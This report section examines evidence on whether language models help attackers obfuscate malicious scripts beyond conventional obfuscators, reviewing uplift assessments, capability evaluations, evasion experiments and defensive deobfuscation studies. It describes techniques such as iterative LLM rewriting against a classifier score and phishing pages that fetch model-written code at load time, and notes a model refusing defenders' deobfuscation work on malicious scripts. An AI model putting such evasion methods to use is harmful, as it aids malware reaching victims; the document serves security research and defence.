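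Threat-intelligence teams, which track attackers, have sometimes used the more relevant baseline of existing tools without AI. In February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to state-backed hacking groups, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave only limited, incremental help with malicious cyber tasks beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools. This assessment covered malicious cyber tasks in general, so it could not show whether GPT-4 helped more or less with obfuscation than with the average task. It also concerns a model from 2023, so it is no guide to current ones.

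OpenAI now describes the situation very differently. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of OpenAI policy proposals from autumn 2026, starts from the view that AI is changing "the speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". It warns that the abilities that help defenders can also help attackers steal passwords and other credentials, exploit vulnerabilities and work faster. It does not compare models with conventional tools for any of these, and obfuscation is not among its examples. The change of tone is good evidence that OpenAI thinks models have become much more useful to attackers overall, but weak evidence about script obfuscation, where conventional tools were already strong.

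### The National Cyber Security Centre's skill tiers

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, rated the uplift it expected AI to give three groups of attackers, divided by skill, over the next two years. The top group consists of highly capable states. The middle group consists of other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised criminals. The third includes less-skilled hackers for hire.

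When the NCSC announced its assessment, it said it expected AI to help relatively unskilled attackers gain access to systems and gather information. It was more cautious about malware. According to Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*, the agency expected AI to make existing methods of developing malware more efficient. But malware development would still depend on human expertise in the near term, so any limited uplift would very probably go to attackers who were already capable. The agency also saw potential for AI to generate malware that evades detection.

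Script obfuscation can be part of both gaining access, where the NCSC expected beginners to benefit, and malware development, where it did not. Disguising an attachment, for example, involves both. The NCSC's caution about malware applies when a rewrite breaks the script, because someone has to notice the fault and repair it. It applies less when a beginner can keep trying until something runs.

In its earlier forecast, which covered a period that has now ended, the NCSC assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI. In its next assessment, which runs to 2027, it again expects only highly capable states to make full use of AI in advanced operations. It expects that most other groups will almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. It thinks AI will very probably increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, not by creating new types of attack.

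In a summary of the same assessment, ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, lists rapidly changing malware to evade detection among the steps that attackers will try to automate. It also expects beginners to benefit from AI tools that other criminals sell as a service. If so, much of the gain would be saved time and more variants, and some beneficiaries might never use a model themselves. BatCloak's buyers benefited in a similar way, because its author did the difficult work for them.

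The NCSC's ratings are expert judgements, and terms such as "highly likely" describe how confident the agency is. The ratings don't include measured evasion rates or hours saved. They are useful for deciding which attackers to study, but not for determining how much any attacker gains.

### What capability evaluations test

Before releasing a model, developers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what it can do. For cybersecurity, these have often been capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

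These scores show that one model outperforms another, but they do not measure uplift because no one attempts the same tasks with conventional tools alone. OpenAI designs its evaluations to find the most that a determined adversary could get from a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a minimum because attackers may later find better methods. This is sensible for judging how dangerous a model could become, but the result may also be far above what a typical criminal would achieve with the public version.

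Under OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, a model reaches the High level if it gives beginners meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The cybersecurity threshold mentions "existing bottlenecks" but doesn't specify a type of attacker or a set of tools for comparison. Trials with human participants could directly compare people using a model with people using only existing tools.

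Other methods divide an attack into stages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the techniques, the stage of the attack and the likely damage. It then advises them to look for bottlenecks where AI could give meaningful uplift.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a method for finding where AI could make attacks easier. They used real attempts to misuse AI to draw up typical attack chains, the stages from preparing an attack to achieving its goal. They then identified the stages that take the most resources and asked where AI could reduce them. A model that removes most of the resources needed for a demanding stage may make attacks worthwhile that were not before, while savings at a stage that already needed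 few resources change little.

By this measure, the importance of obfuscation depends on the attacker. Someone who is content with a free tool has almost nothing to save. Someone who writes a private obfuscator has to change it each time scanners start detecting it. That may take a lot of skilled work, which a model could reduce. The evasion rate might not change in either case.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that evaluations often overlook evasion, detection avoidance, obfuscation and persistence (keeping access to a machine after breaking in). They judged that AI shows significant potential in these areas, which makes the omission more important. However, their assessment includes no figure for how much better a model disguises a script than an obfuscator does.

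The published results for the models of 2026 still do not show how much these models add to existing obfuscation tools. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The designation shows very high general ability in cyberattacks, but it does not measure how well Astra disguises an existing script or whether a beginner would do this better with Astra than with an obfuscation kit.

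The results for GPT-6 Cyber have a similar focus. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model completed 95% of its tasks in a test of attacks on business software. Another test measured whether it stayed within the limits of its assignment, but none of these results measures obfuscation.

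Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 covered whole operations. Help Net Security reports that CyScenarioBench has ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multistage attack under realistic constraints. The company made five attempts at each challenge for each level of access:

| Access | Attempts | Blocked at some point | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
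| Verified defenders | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Verified attack testers | 50 | 0 | 34 |

The same model completed two-thirds of the operations for some users and none for others. Uplift therefore depends on access as well as ability, and a test without safeguards may show little about what an ordinary account can do. The safeguards apply to openly hostile tasks, but a request to obfuscate a script can be harder to judge because software companies have legitimate reasons to make the same request.

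A total score for a multistage operation does not show how well the model performed at any one stage. The model may have completed the operation without needing to obfuscate anything, or it may have obfuscated its code badly in a test that had no scanner to detect it. Strong programmers are often good at obfuscation, and it is reasonable to expect the same of models. But assessors need to know how much a model adds to conventional tools, which a general score does not measure.

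### Do high thresholds miss small gains?

If better obfuscation cannot cross a threshold for severe harm, developers could release models that help a great many attackers a little without crossing any threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that better obfuscation lets 100,000 attackers each cause an additional $10,000 of damage a year. The total of $1 billion would be a serious loss for the victims, but it is less than a hundredth of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The damage would also build up gradually in small amounts, so it would fit poorly with the criterion that harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

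*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, makes a related criticism. It calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that a model must automate operations to reach it, even though models might give human attackers a massive boost well before that.

The commentary's author also replies that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that people can use only through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. Small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before anything larger. Developers can add that a threshold for disasters was never meant to be their only protection. OpenAI states that its other safeguards address many harms below that severity, and it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention. If every small improvement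 in an attacker's tools triggered the strictest measures, companies could hardly release a model that writes code.

This argument supports a high threshold, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect that somebody will notice small gains, because obfuscation is meant to prevent detection. For example, no engine on VirusTotal had flagged the files in the Colombian campaign. A disguised script that succeeds also carries no reliable sign of whether a model helped to write it. The model's developer may see the request, but it can look like one from a software company protecting its product. Developers also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

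The objection is therefore right that a model can stay below every published threshold and still help attackers disguise scripts, but it does not show that the help is large. The $1 billion in the example is based on an assumption about how much each attacker gains over existing obfuscators and kits. Neither a threshold nor a general cyber score measures that gain.

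## Experiments that compare language models with obfuscators

A fair comparison would give a language model and an obfuscator the same malicious scripts and number of attempts, test the results against the same scanners, and count those that both work and escape detection. Several research teams have run part of such an experiment. In the best-known example, Unit 42 reported in December 2024 that a model could rewrite malicious JavaScript until detectors no longer flagged it.

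### Unit 42's rewriting experiment

Unit 42 considered models poor at writing malware from scratch, so it tested them on the easier task of rewriting existing malware. The team had an unnamed model rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts, each in several ways.

Every rewrite went through two automatic checks. First, a behaviour-analysis tool simulated the paths the rewritten script could take and listed what it would do, such as redirecting the visitor or changing the page. If the list differed from the original script's, the program discarded the rewrite. Then one of Unit 42's own classifiers scored how malicious each remaining version looked. The program kept the version whose score had fallen most and began another round from it.

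At the end of this search, the classifier judged 88% of the scripts benign, although it had judged the originals malicious.

Unit 42 illustrates the process with a script from a phishing page that stole passwords. The classifier gave the original a score of almost 1, the maximum, and 13 vendors on VirusTotal flagged it. The score was still about 0.91 after two changes but fell below 0.01 after a third. No vendor flagged the final version, even four days later.

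The experiment is good evidence that a model can produce working variants in bulk without manual correction, and that a static classifier can miss most of them. The VirusTotal result is some evidence that the variants can also evade other detectors, because the search used only Unit 42's classifier and other vendors' engines still missed the script. But that result covers one script, chosen as an illustration. Unit 42 writes that detections fell significantly for its samples in general but gives no other counts. Some of the 13 detections may also have relied on an exact fingerprint of the file.

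The 88% is the share of scripts for which the whole search succeeded, not the model's success rate. Unit 42 does not report how many rewrites the behaviour check rejected. An attacker without such a check would have to find the broken scripts by other means.

The search also used the classifier's exact score after every rewrite, which few attackers have. Someone attacking a commercial product usually learns only whether it raised an alarm. Unit 42 lists five kinds of rewrite as examples. With five, the search could score up to 15 versions of each script (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) and keep the best from each round. Picking the best of many attempts lowers the score even if the rewriting is mediocre.

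### Entropy is not a detection rate

Unit 42 compared its model with a conventional tool, obfuscator.io. This was a sensible choice, since *OBsmith* cites a Google investigation that found obfuscator.io to be the dominant JavaScript obfuscator. Unit 42 applied both, with similar techniques, to a random selection of scripts and measured the entropy of the results.

Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable the characters in a text are. The usual formula is

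H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the text that each character makes up, and the sum runs over all the characters that occur. The text "aaaa" has an entropy of 0 bits per character, because the next character is never in doubt. "abab" has 1 bit and "abcd" has 2. Ordinary code uses some letters far more than others, which keeps its entropy down. Random-looking names and encoded strings spread the characters more evenly and raise it.

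The model's scripts were much closer in entropy to the originals than obfuscator.io's scripts were. Unit 42 concludes that the model's code looks more organic, and that this gives attackers another reason to use a language model.

The measurement supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Entropy depends only on how often each character occurs, so reversing all the characters in a script would make it useless without changing its entropy. Two scripts with equal entropy can therefore look very different to a scanner. Unit 42 also does not report how many of obfuscator.io's scripts its classifier or VirusTotal detected.

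High entropy seems to help some detectors. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages from npm. Packages that combined four or more obfuscation techniques set off more detection tools than any other group, which the paper attributes to the traces of heavy obfuscation, including raised entropy. However, packages with two or three techniques set off fewer tools than packages with only one. Obfuscation did not affect detectors that looked at which system functions a package called. The packages came from many different attackers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that how well a conventional obfuscator evades detection depends a good deal on how heavily the attacker uses it. Comparing a language model with a single setting of obfuscator.io could therefore make obfuscator.io look worse than it is.

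Unit 42's own example also fits poorly with the argument about natural-looking code. In the phishing script, the model replaced a descriptive variable name with the single letter "a", as a minifier would. A programmer would find the result less natural than the original, yet the script reached zero detections.

### The missing control

All three changes to the phishing script were of kinds that minifiers and obfuscators have made for years. Unit 42 did not repeat the search with an obfuscator in place of the model, using the same scripts, behaviour check, classifier and number of attempts. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 88% is due to the model and how much to the search.

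Unit 42's published results are compatible with either a small or a large gain from the model. If the obfuscator had changed the verdict for 80% of the scripts, the model would have added eight percentage points, and an attacker with access to the score would have had little reason to prefer the model. If the obfuscator had changed the verdict for only 30%, the model would have added 58 points.

There is reason to expect the obfuscator to do well, since HideNoSeek got 99.98% of its variants past a classifier without a language model. It was tested on different scripts and against a different classifier, so the percentages are not comparable, but conventional software can clearly reach a rate of 88% under favourable conditions.

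There is also reason to expect the model to outperform an obfuscator. One kind of rewrite that Unit 42 lists is reimplementing a function, which models do easily and an obfuscator's fixed rules do badly. If most of the successes depended on this, an obfuscator could not have matched them, but Unit 42 does not break down the results by kind of rewrite.

Unit 42's experiment lacked this control, which would not have been hard to run. *JsDeObsBench* (2025), a test of how well models can undo obfuscation, did most of what the control requires. It used the same obfuscator to build a collection of 4,515 malicious scripts, then ran them again to check that their behaviour had not changed.

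### Retraining the classifier

Unit 42 also used the rewritten scripts for defence. It took phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, had the model produce 10,000 different rewrites of them, and added these to the classifier's training data. The retrained classifier detected 10% more of the real malicious scripts from 2022 onward.

This test is better than most because the data were split by date, so the classifier had to recognise scripts newer than the ones it had learned from. Unit 42 suggests that the additional training made the classifier less sensitive to superficial changes. Unit 42's examples from November 2024 fit that explanation. They were phishing scripts that were new to VirusTotal but similar to known ones, with new variable names, comments or small differences in function. One resembled a script that first appeared in May 2022.

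The result does not establish that the retrained classifier holds up against a language model. Unit 42 does not attribute the later scripts to language models, and the period begins before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Repeating the search against the retrained classifier would have tested this directly by showing whether the 88% figure fell, but Unit 42 reports no such figure.

Unit 42 does not say whether the 10% is relative or absolute, so a detection rate of, say, 70% could have risen to 77% or to 80%. It also does not report how often the retrained classifier flagged harmless scripts. Retraining can make a classifier flag most harmless scripts, as it did with HideNoSeek's output. Unit 42 could hardly have put its new detector into a commercial product with an error rate like that, so the rate was probably much lower. A control would have helped here too, because if 10,000 scripts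 from an ordinary obfuscator had raised detection as much, the language model would have added nothing for the defenders either.

### Can a model replace an obfuscator?

*On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 thesis by Andreea-Ioana Cîrstoiu and Siyu Heng, two students in Gothenburg, directly compares a language model with a conventional obfuscator, which Unit 42's study does not. The thesis did not involve malware or scanners. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, and the obfuscator was JavaScript Obfuscator, the program behind obfuscator.io.

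The students used 30 solutions to programming exercises, ten each at an easy, medium and hard level, none longer than 64 lines. They had the model obfuscate each solution repeatedly, with five sets of instructions, and collected 500 outputs. They then ran the tests that came with each exercise on the outputs.

Of the 500 outputs, 364 (72.8%) passed all their tests. Every output of JavaScript Obfuscator passed, at all five settings the students tried.

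Both figures are probably too high, because most exercises had only two or three tests. Obfuscators and minifiers did much worse on Skolka and colleagues' far larger test suites. The thesis shows that the tool was more reliable than the model on easy material, but not that the tool never fails.

The model's reliability also depended on which examples the user included in the instructions. For the same exercises, different examples raised the share of working outputs from 62% to 74% at the easy level and from 72% to 88% at the medium level. Retrying did not always help. All ten attempts at one hard exercise failed, and five of them contained the same mistake, assigning a new value to a constant.

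The students used CodeBLEU, a similarity score between 0 and 1, to measure how much the code had changed. It averages four comparisons between the two programs: their sequences of words and symbols, the same sequences with more weight on the language's keywords, their syntax trees, and how values pass from one variable to another. A low score means the obfuscated program differs a lot from the original. The students calculated it only for outputs that worked.

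| | Model, average | JavaScript Obfuscator at its default setting, average |
|---|---|---|
| Easy exercises | 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Medium exercises | 0.41 and 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Hard exercises | 0.48 | 0.22 |

(The easy and medium levels have two figures for the model because the students tried two sets of instructions for each.)

The model changed the code less than the tool did at every level, and it changed the most complicated code least. One of its outputs scored 0.909 and was nearly identical to the original program. At both levels where the students tried two sets of instructions, the set that produced more working outputs also changed the code less, so the model was reliable partly because it made fewer changes.

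The gap is clearer when the two measures are combined. The tool's default setting never scored above 0.301, while only 64 of the model's 500 outputs (about 13%) both worked and scored below 0.3.

The students wanted to know whether a model could produce patterns that standard deobfuscators cannot reverse, and whether it could replace existing obfuscators. They left the first question to future research, so the thesis has no evidence on resistance to deobfuscators. On the second, their results indicate that this model could not replace existing obfuscators. It could apply basic obfuscation, but the conventional tool did significantly better.

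It is less certain how much this tells us about attackers. CodeBLEU measures how much the code changes, and an attacker may care more about whether it looks harmless. The students' instructions also used JavaScript Obfuscator's output as examples, which in effect asked the model to imitate the tool, and much of the model's output resembled what the tool produces at its weaker settings. An attacker gains nothing from a less reliable imitation of an obfuscator, but the thesis did not test the natural-looking rewriting that Unit 42 considers the model's main advantage.

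### Web shells: a comparison that favours the model

The closest thing to a direct comparison on malicious scripts is a study of web shells, which are scripts that attackers plant on web servers to control them remotely. Many are written in PHP, a server-side language. In *Large Language Models are Few-shot Generators*, Ma, Han and Zhou (2024) had three models rewrite 1,091 web shells each. They compared the results with an existing collection of web shells obfuscated by a genetic algorithm, a conventional search method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that work best.

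| | Escaped detection on VirusTotal | Still worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 40.9% |
| Code Llama 34B | 63.6% | 30.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3% | 100% |
| Original web shells | 12.3% | 100% |

The first column includes scripts that no longer worked. An attacker needs scripts that both work and escape. Ma and colleagues do not report the share that did both, but we can calculate a range from their figures. For GPT-4, 88.6% of the scripts escaped and 45% were broken. The share that worked and escaped was therefore between 43.6%, if every broken script escaped, and 55%, if every working script did. Both limits are well above the genetic algorithm's 23.3%.

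Either of the other two models could be better or worse than the genetic algorithm. The share for GPT-3.5 is between 15.6% and 40.9%, and the share for Code Llama is between zero and 30.2%.

GPT-4's lead of at least 20 points is the best published evidence that a model can disguise scripts better than a conventional method, but it has serious weaknesses as a measure of uplift. The genetic algorithm's collection came from another research project that started from different web shells, which may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues also counted a script as detected only if at least 13 engines flagged it, so a script flagged by 12 counted as undetected, even though a product from any one of those vendors might have stopped it. Finally, the models went through a long process in which they produced several candidates at each step and voted for the best, and the researchers did not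 put a standard obfuscator through anything similar.

Later research on web shells has not filled the gap. *A Reward-driven Automated Webshell Malicious-code Generator for Red-teaming* (2025) also measures escape and survival, but the methods it compares include a model with no additional training for the task and Ma and colleagues' method. This comparison can show which way of using a model is best, but not whether the attacker needed a model.

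### What carries over from other kinds of code

Two studies of compiled software are often cited alongside these. Scanners examine compiled programs and scripts differently, so detection rates for compiled programs are weak evidence about scripts. The studies are more useful for what they show about measurement.

Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Obfuscate Code?*, tested several models on assembly code, a readable notation for a processor's individual instructions. They considered it impossible to check whether the obfuscated code still worked at the scale of their tests, so they measured how much its entropy had changed and how similar its text was to the original. They treat a change in entropy of 10 to 20% as good obfuscation, a smaller change as too little, and a larger one as a sign that the code may no longer do the same thing.

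Unit 42 interpreted entropy in the opposite way to Mohseni and colleagues. It counted entropy close to the original script's in the model's favour, because the result looked natural. By the standard of Mohseni and colleagues, the same result could mean that the model had hardly changed the script. We cannot tell from entropy alone which interpretation is right, which is another reason to count detections and working scripts instead.

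The models' results differed widely. Three malware specialists ranked the outputs of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeekCoder-v2 highest, while Llama 3.1, in a version about fifty times larger than the one in the Gothenburg thesis, stopped producing valid assembly code when the instructions contained ten or more examples. One model's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting another's, even within the same generation. The study also provides an unintended baseline, because the researchers built the 328,200 obfuscated samples with simple Python scripts that used fixed rules to perform the same three kinds of obfuscation the models had difficulty learning.

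*LLMalMorph* (2025) went further and used real malware, scanners and a conventional obfuscator. Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, rewrote parts of ten Windows programs written in C or C++, and the researchers submitted the resulting 618 variants to VirusTotal. About 73% of the variants had a lower detection rate (the share of engines that flag a file) than the original. The reductions were modest for most programs. For one remote-control program, for example, the average detection rate fell from 76.5% to 64.7%.

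Many of the variants that fewer engines flagged no longer behaved like the original program. The researchers compared the sequence of requests each program made to Windows and found that the share of these variants that kept the original behaviour ranged from 20% for one program to 86% for another. On a second scanning service, instructions to obfuscate raised the detection rate of the simplest program from 27% to as much as 41%.

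The researchers also ran Malguise on four of the programs. Malguise alters finished programs by automated search, without using a language model. The figures are the share of VirusTotal engines that flagged the result.

| Program | Malguise | *LLMalMorph* | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 61.6% | 63.2% | +1.6 |
| Dexter | 78.2% | 72.2% | −6.0 |
| Conti | 66.7% | 63.7% | −3.0 |
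| Babuk | 72.7% | 70.3% | −2.4 |

On average, the model did about 2.4 points better than Malguise, which the researchers call a marginal improvement. The comparison is rough because Malguise produced one variant of each program and targeted a particular classifier, while the model's figures are averages over all its variants, including broken ones. Malguise also works on a finished program, whereas the model needed the source code, which most attackers who use someone else's malware don't have. Attackers who use scripts don't have this problem, because a script is already source code.

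The evidence on repairing the variants applies better to scripts. One of the researchers, an expert in this kind of malware, spent 13.67 hours getting the 618 variants to compile, or about 80 seconds each. That is little time for an expert, but a beginner would first have to learn C++ and the Windows functions the programs use. Scripts are easier to repair, but their faults are harder to notice. A compiler rejects many faulty programs, while an interpreter may run a faulty script until it reaches the bad line. Most of the errors in the Gothenburg thesis were of this kind.

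### Scripts written while the page is open

In all these experiments, the attacker uses the model beforehand and sends out the finished script. Unit 42 later built a proof of concept in which the model writes the script while the victim has the page open. The page contains no malicious code when it arrives. It requests the code from a public language-model service, and the browser runs what comes back, which turns the page into a fake login form. Each visitor gets a script that is worded differently but does the same thing.

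Unlike rewriting in advance, this leaves no malicious script for a scanner to compare with known ones when it inspects the page on its way to the victim. The code then comes from a service that many companies allow their staff to use. Text that describes code is also harder for a scanner to evaluate than encoded code, which it can often decode.

Attackers already used much of the rest of the method. According to Unit 42, 36% of the malicious pages it detects each day assemble some of their code in the browser, and attackers have long hidden behind trusted websites. They could also give every victim a different file before language models existed. The page still has to display a login form and send the password somewhere, which is why Unit 42 recommends behavioural analysis inside the browser as the most effective defence. The method also makes the attack depend on a company that can see and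 block its requests.

The proof of concept shows that such an attack is possible. The final version produced working code "in most instances", but Unit 42 gives no exact success rate and no detection rates. It also did not compare the page with one that fetched a conventionally obfuscated script from a trusted website. That comparison would show whether the attacker gains from the model or only from fetching the code after the page loads.

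### How far the older results still hold

None of these studies compares language models with obfuscators fairly, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used both a current model and a standard obfuscator to obfuscate the same malicious scripts. Much of the recent research, including *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) and *Digital Camouflage* (2025), instead tests how well defenders' language models detect malicious or vulnerable code after conventional obfuscation.

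The models in the published comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and this affects their results in different ways.

The working rates are probably too low for today's best models, which are much better at programming. The older results already show signs of this. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which only 211 of 400 malware variants produced by GPT-3.5 compiled into working programs. In the web-shell study, GPT-4 broke fewer scripts than GPT-3.5 did. A current model that is willing to do the task would very likely score above 72.8% on the exercises in the Gothenburg thesis, but the obfuscator already scored 100%, so the model could at best match it on that measure. The small model in the thesis may also still represent what an attacker can run on an old computer.

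The evasion rates are harder to update. A better model may write more convincing code, but developers have also had two more years to train scanners on code that models wrote. Unit 42 began changing its detector as part of the same study that reported the 88%. That figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a rewritten script gets past a scanner today, and there is no good basis for adjusting it up or down.

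Using newer models would not fix the faults in these experiments. Even if a researcher repeated Unit 42's search with the best model of 2026 and reached 99%, the result would not show how much the model had added, because an obfuscator might have reached 98%.

The table gives the conventional baseline, the measure and the result for each study.

| Study | Conventional baseline | Outcome measured | Working rate | Result |
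|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, rewriting (2024) | obfuscator.io, for entropy only | Classifier's verdict; VirusTotal count for one script; entropy | Not reported; the search discarded broken rewrites | 88% of scripts judged benign; one script went from 13 detections to none; entropy closer to the original than obfuscator.io's |
| *On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* | JavaScript Obfuscator, same exercises | Tests passed; similarity to the original | Model 72.8%, tool 100% | Model changed the code less than the tool's default setting did |
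| Ma and colleagues | Web shells from a genetic algorithm, different originals | Fewer than 13 detections on VirusTotal | GPT-4 55%, genetic algorithm 100% | 88.6% escaped with GPT-4, 23.3% with the genetic algorithm, broken scripts included |
| Mohseni and colleagues | None tested as a competitor | Change in entropy; text similarity; ranking by specialists | Not measured | Large differences between models; no detector tested |
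| *LLMalMorph* | Malguise, on four of ten programs | Share of engines that flagged the program | 20–86% of variants with lower detection, depending on the program | About 2.4 points fewer detections than Malguise on VirusTotal |
| Unit 42, script written during the visit | None | Whether the phishing page worked | "Most instances" | Working page; no detection rates |

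## Tests of whether obfuscated scripts survive modern defences

Most experiments comparing language models with obfuscators tested only static detection. Many defenders also run suspicious scripts, inspect code just before it runs, or turn obfuscated code back into readable code. Language models can help with deobfuscation, so they may strengthen defenders as well as attackers.

### Watching a script run

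A sandbox is an isolated machine on which a security product runs a suspicious file. The sandbox records what the file does, such as which web addresses it contacts and which files it writes, no matter how well the attacker disguised the code.

Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* that sandboxes take substantial resources to run at scale and that some malware behaves differently under observation. They cite a figure of about 1.2 million previously unseen files a day for large analysis platforms. Running each file for two minutes would keep nearly 1,700 machines busy around the clock. Defenders therefore need checks that use less computing to decide which files to run, and a script that passes those checks may never reach the sandbox.

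AMSI (Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface) lets the antivirus product on the user's computer check each block of PowerShell code, after any decoding, just before it runs. But *PowerPeeler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PowerShell does not pass on the results of calculations inside the block, and reports that attackers have exploited this gap heavily. The antivirus product also still has to decide whether the text it receives is malicious, so a natural-looking rewrite could in principle help an attacker here too.

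PowerShell can also log the blocks of code it runs. Logging does not stop an attack, but it can let an analyst see the decoded code afterwards. This helps only if an administrator has turned on full logging and someone reads the log.

Endpoint products run on each protected computer and detect malicious scripts by their behaviour. A script has usually begun to act before the product can raise an alarm, so the response has to be quick. The products also have to allow administrators' own scripts, which do many of the same things as malicious ones.

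### Deobfuscating PowerShell without a language model

PowerPeeler is a modified version of PowerShell that deobfuscates a script by running it. It records the result of each calculation and replaces the obfuscated code with that result. If a script contains encrypted text and the key, PowerPeeler can recover the text because the script decrypts it as it runs.

Li and colleagues tested PowerPeeler and other tools on 100 scripts, half of them malicious. They obfuscated each script two or three times with an extended version of Invoke-Obfuscation, then checked by hand whether each tool had recovered the original meaning. PowerPeeler recovered it for 95 scripts, the next-best conventional tool for 46, and GPT-4 for 17. The emulator-based program by Li, Chen and colleagues recovered it for 15, and three other tools for four or fewer.

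The comparison probably favours PowerPeeler, because its developers chose the obfuscation methods and extended the obfuscator to cover them. They also tested it on 4,645 obfuscated scripts from real collections. PowerPeeler's output had a "semantic consistency" of over 97%, which they judged by the sequence of important system functions the scripts called.

PowerPeeler needs a complete script that runs, and it recovers only the parts that execute during that run, so it has some of the same limitations as a sandbox.

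An extended version of a free obfuscator that already existed in 2017 defeated five of the six conventional deobfuscators more than half the time. An attacker whose target used one of those five had little need for a language model.

### Language models as deobfuscators

*JsDeObsBench* compared six language models with two free conventional JavaScript deobfuscators, JS-deobfuscator and Synchrony. The models were GPT-4o and five smaller ones that anyone can download: CodeLlama, Llama 3.1, Codestral, Mixtral and DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers used seven methods to obfuscate 1,298 harmless solutions to programming exercises, had the models and tools deobfuscate them, and ran the exercises' tests on the results.

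| | Valid syntax | Ran correctly | Simplification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.38 |
| Codestral | 99.0% | 84.2% | 0.36 |
| Average of all six models | 97.2% | 62.6% | 0.30 |
| JS-deobfuscator | 100% | 84.0% | 0.02 |
| Synchrony | 100% | 83.5% | 0.22 |

On average, the models produced invalid code in 2.76% of cases and code that did not run correctly in 37.40%, compared with 0% and 16.25% for the tools. The share of model outputs that ran correctly ranged from 30% for Mixtral to 93% for GPT-4o. The tools' failures came almost entirely from one kind of obfuscation, where only two of the 1,298 programs passed.

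The simplification score measures how much shorter the code became:

S = 1 − (length after deobfuscation ÷ length before)

Length here is the number of operators in the code plus the items they act on, so GPT-4o's score of 0.38 means it shortened the code by 38%. The paper reports that language models scored 1.72 times better. This figure appears to compare the best model, GPT-4o, with the better tool, Synchrony, since the ratio of the averages is larger than 1.72.

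A model can get a high simplification score with incorrect code, because leaving out most of what a script does also shortens it. On the study's 4,515 malicious scripts, Mixtral had the highest simplification score, 0.64, but only 3% of its output behaved correctly.

All the models did badly on the malicious scripts. On average, 14.89% of their output behaved correctly, compared with about 85% for the two tools. GPT-4o often refused the task, and only a third of its responses were valid code. A defender who relies on a public model can lose its help when the script is malicious, although attackers' requests may trigger refusals too.

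Code that will not run may still help an analyst, who mainly wants to know what the script does and which servers it contacts. If a model's version is missing a bracket but shows that the script downloads a program from a certain address and starts it, the analyst can block the address and look for other computers that have contacted it. The models also gave variables meaningful names, whereas Synchrony kept the meaningless ones.

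A model's misreading of a script is more dangerous when it looks plausible. In one case, a model changed the order in which a program joined three pieces of text. If the pieces had formed a web address, an analyst might have blocked the wrong address. An analyst can check a model's reading before acting on it, but an automatic blocking system needs something more reliable.

### Finding hidden addresses

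Two studies from 2026 tested whether models could find the details that defenders most want from a script. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) hid an IP address (the numerical address of a computer on a network) in 336 harmless JavaScript programs. They made a plain version of each program and 12 versions with different levels of concealment, 4,368 files in total. They then asked five models whether each file contained an address and, if so, which one.

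Four of the five models found almost every address when the researchers had only renamed variables, added dead code, restructured the program or written the address in a common encoding. All five failed almost completely when the researchers encrypted the address, even though the key and decryption code were in the same file. A weak cipher hid the address as well as a strong one. The models apparently recognised patterns in the text but did not work through the decryption.

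The models invented some answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a false answer in 4.8% of its queries, and one made-up address accounted for 206 wrong answers across the study. A defender who automatically blocked every address a model returned could cut off a harmless computer.

These models date from about 2024, but Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer ones and real malware. They collected 634 malicious scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript. Two experts identified by hand 2,580 web addresses, IP addresses and file names that a reader could recover from the code alone. The table gives the share that the two best models recovered.

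| How the script hides the item | Items | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 858 | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| One standard step, such as a common encoding | 315 | 88.6% | 86.0% |
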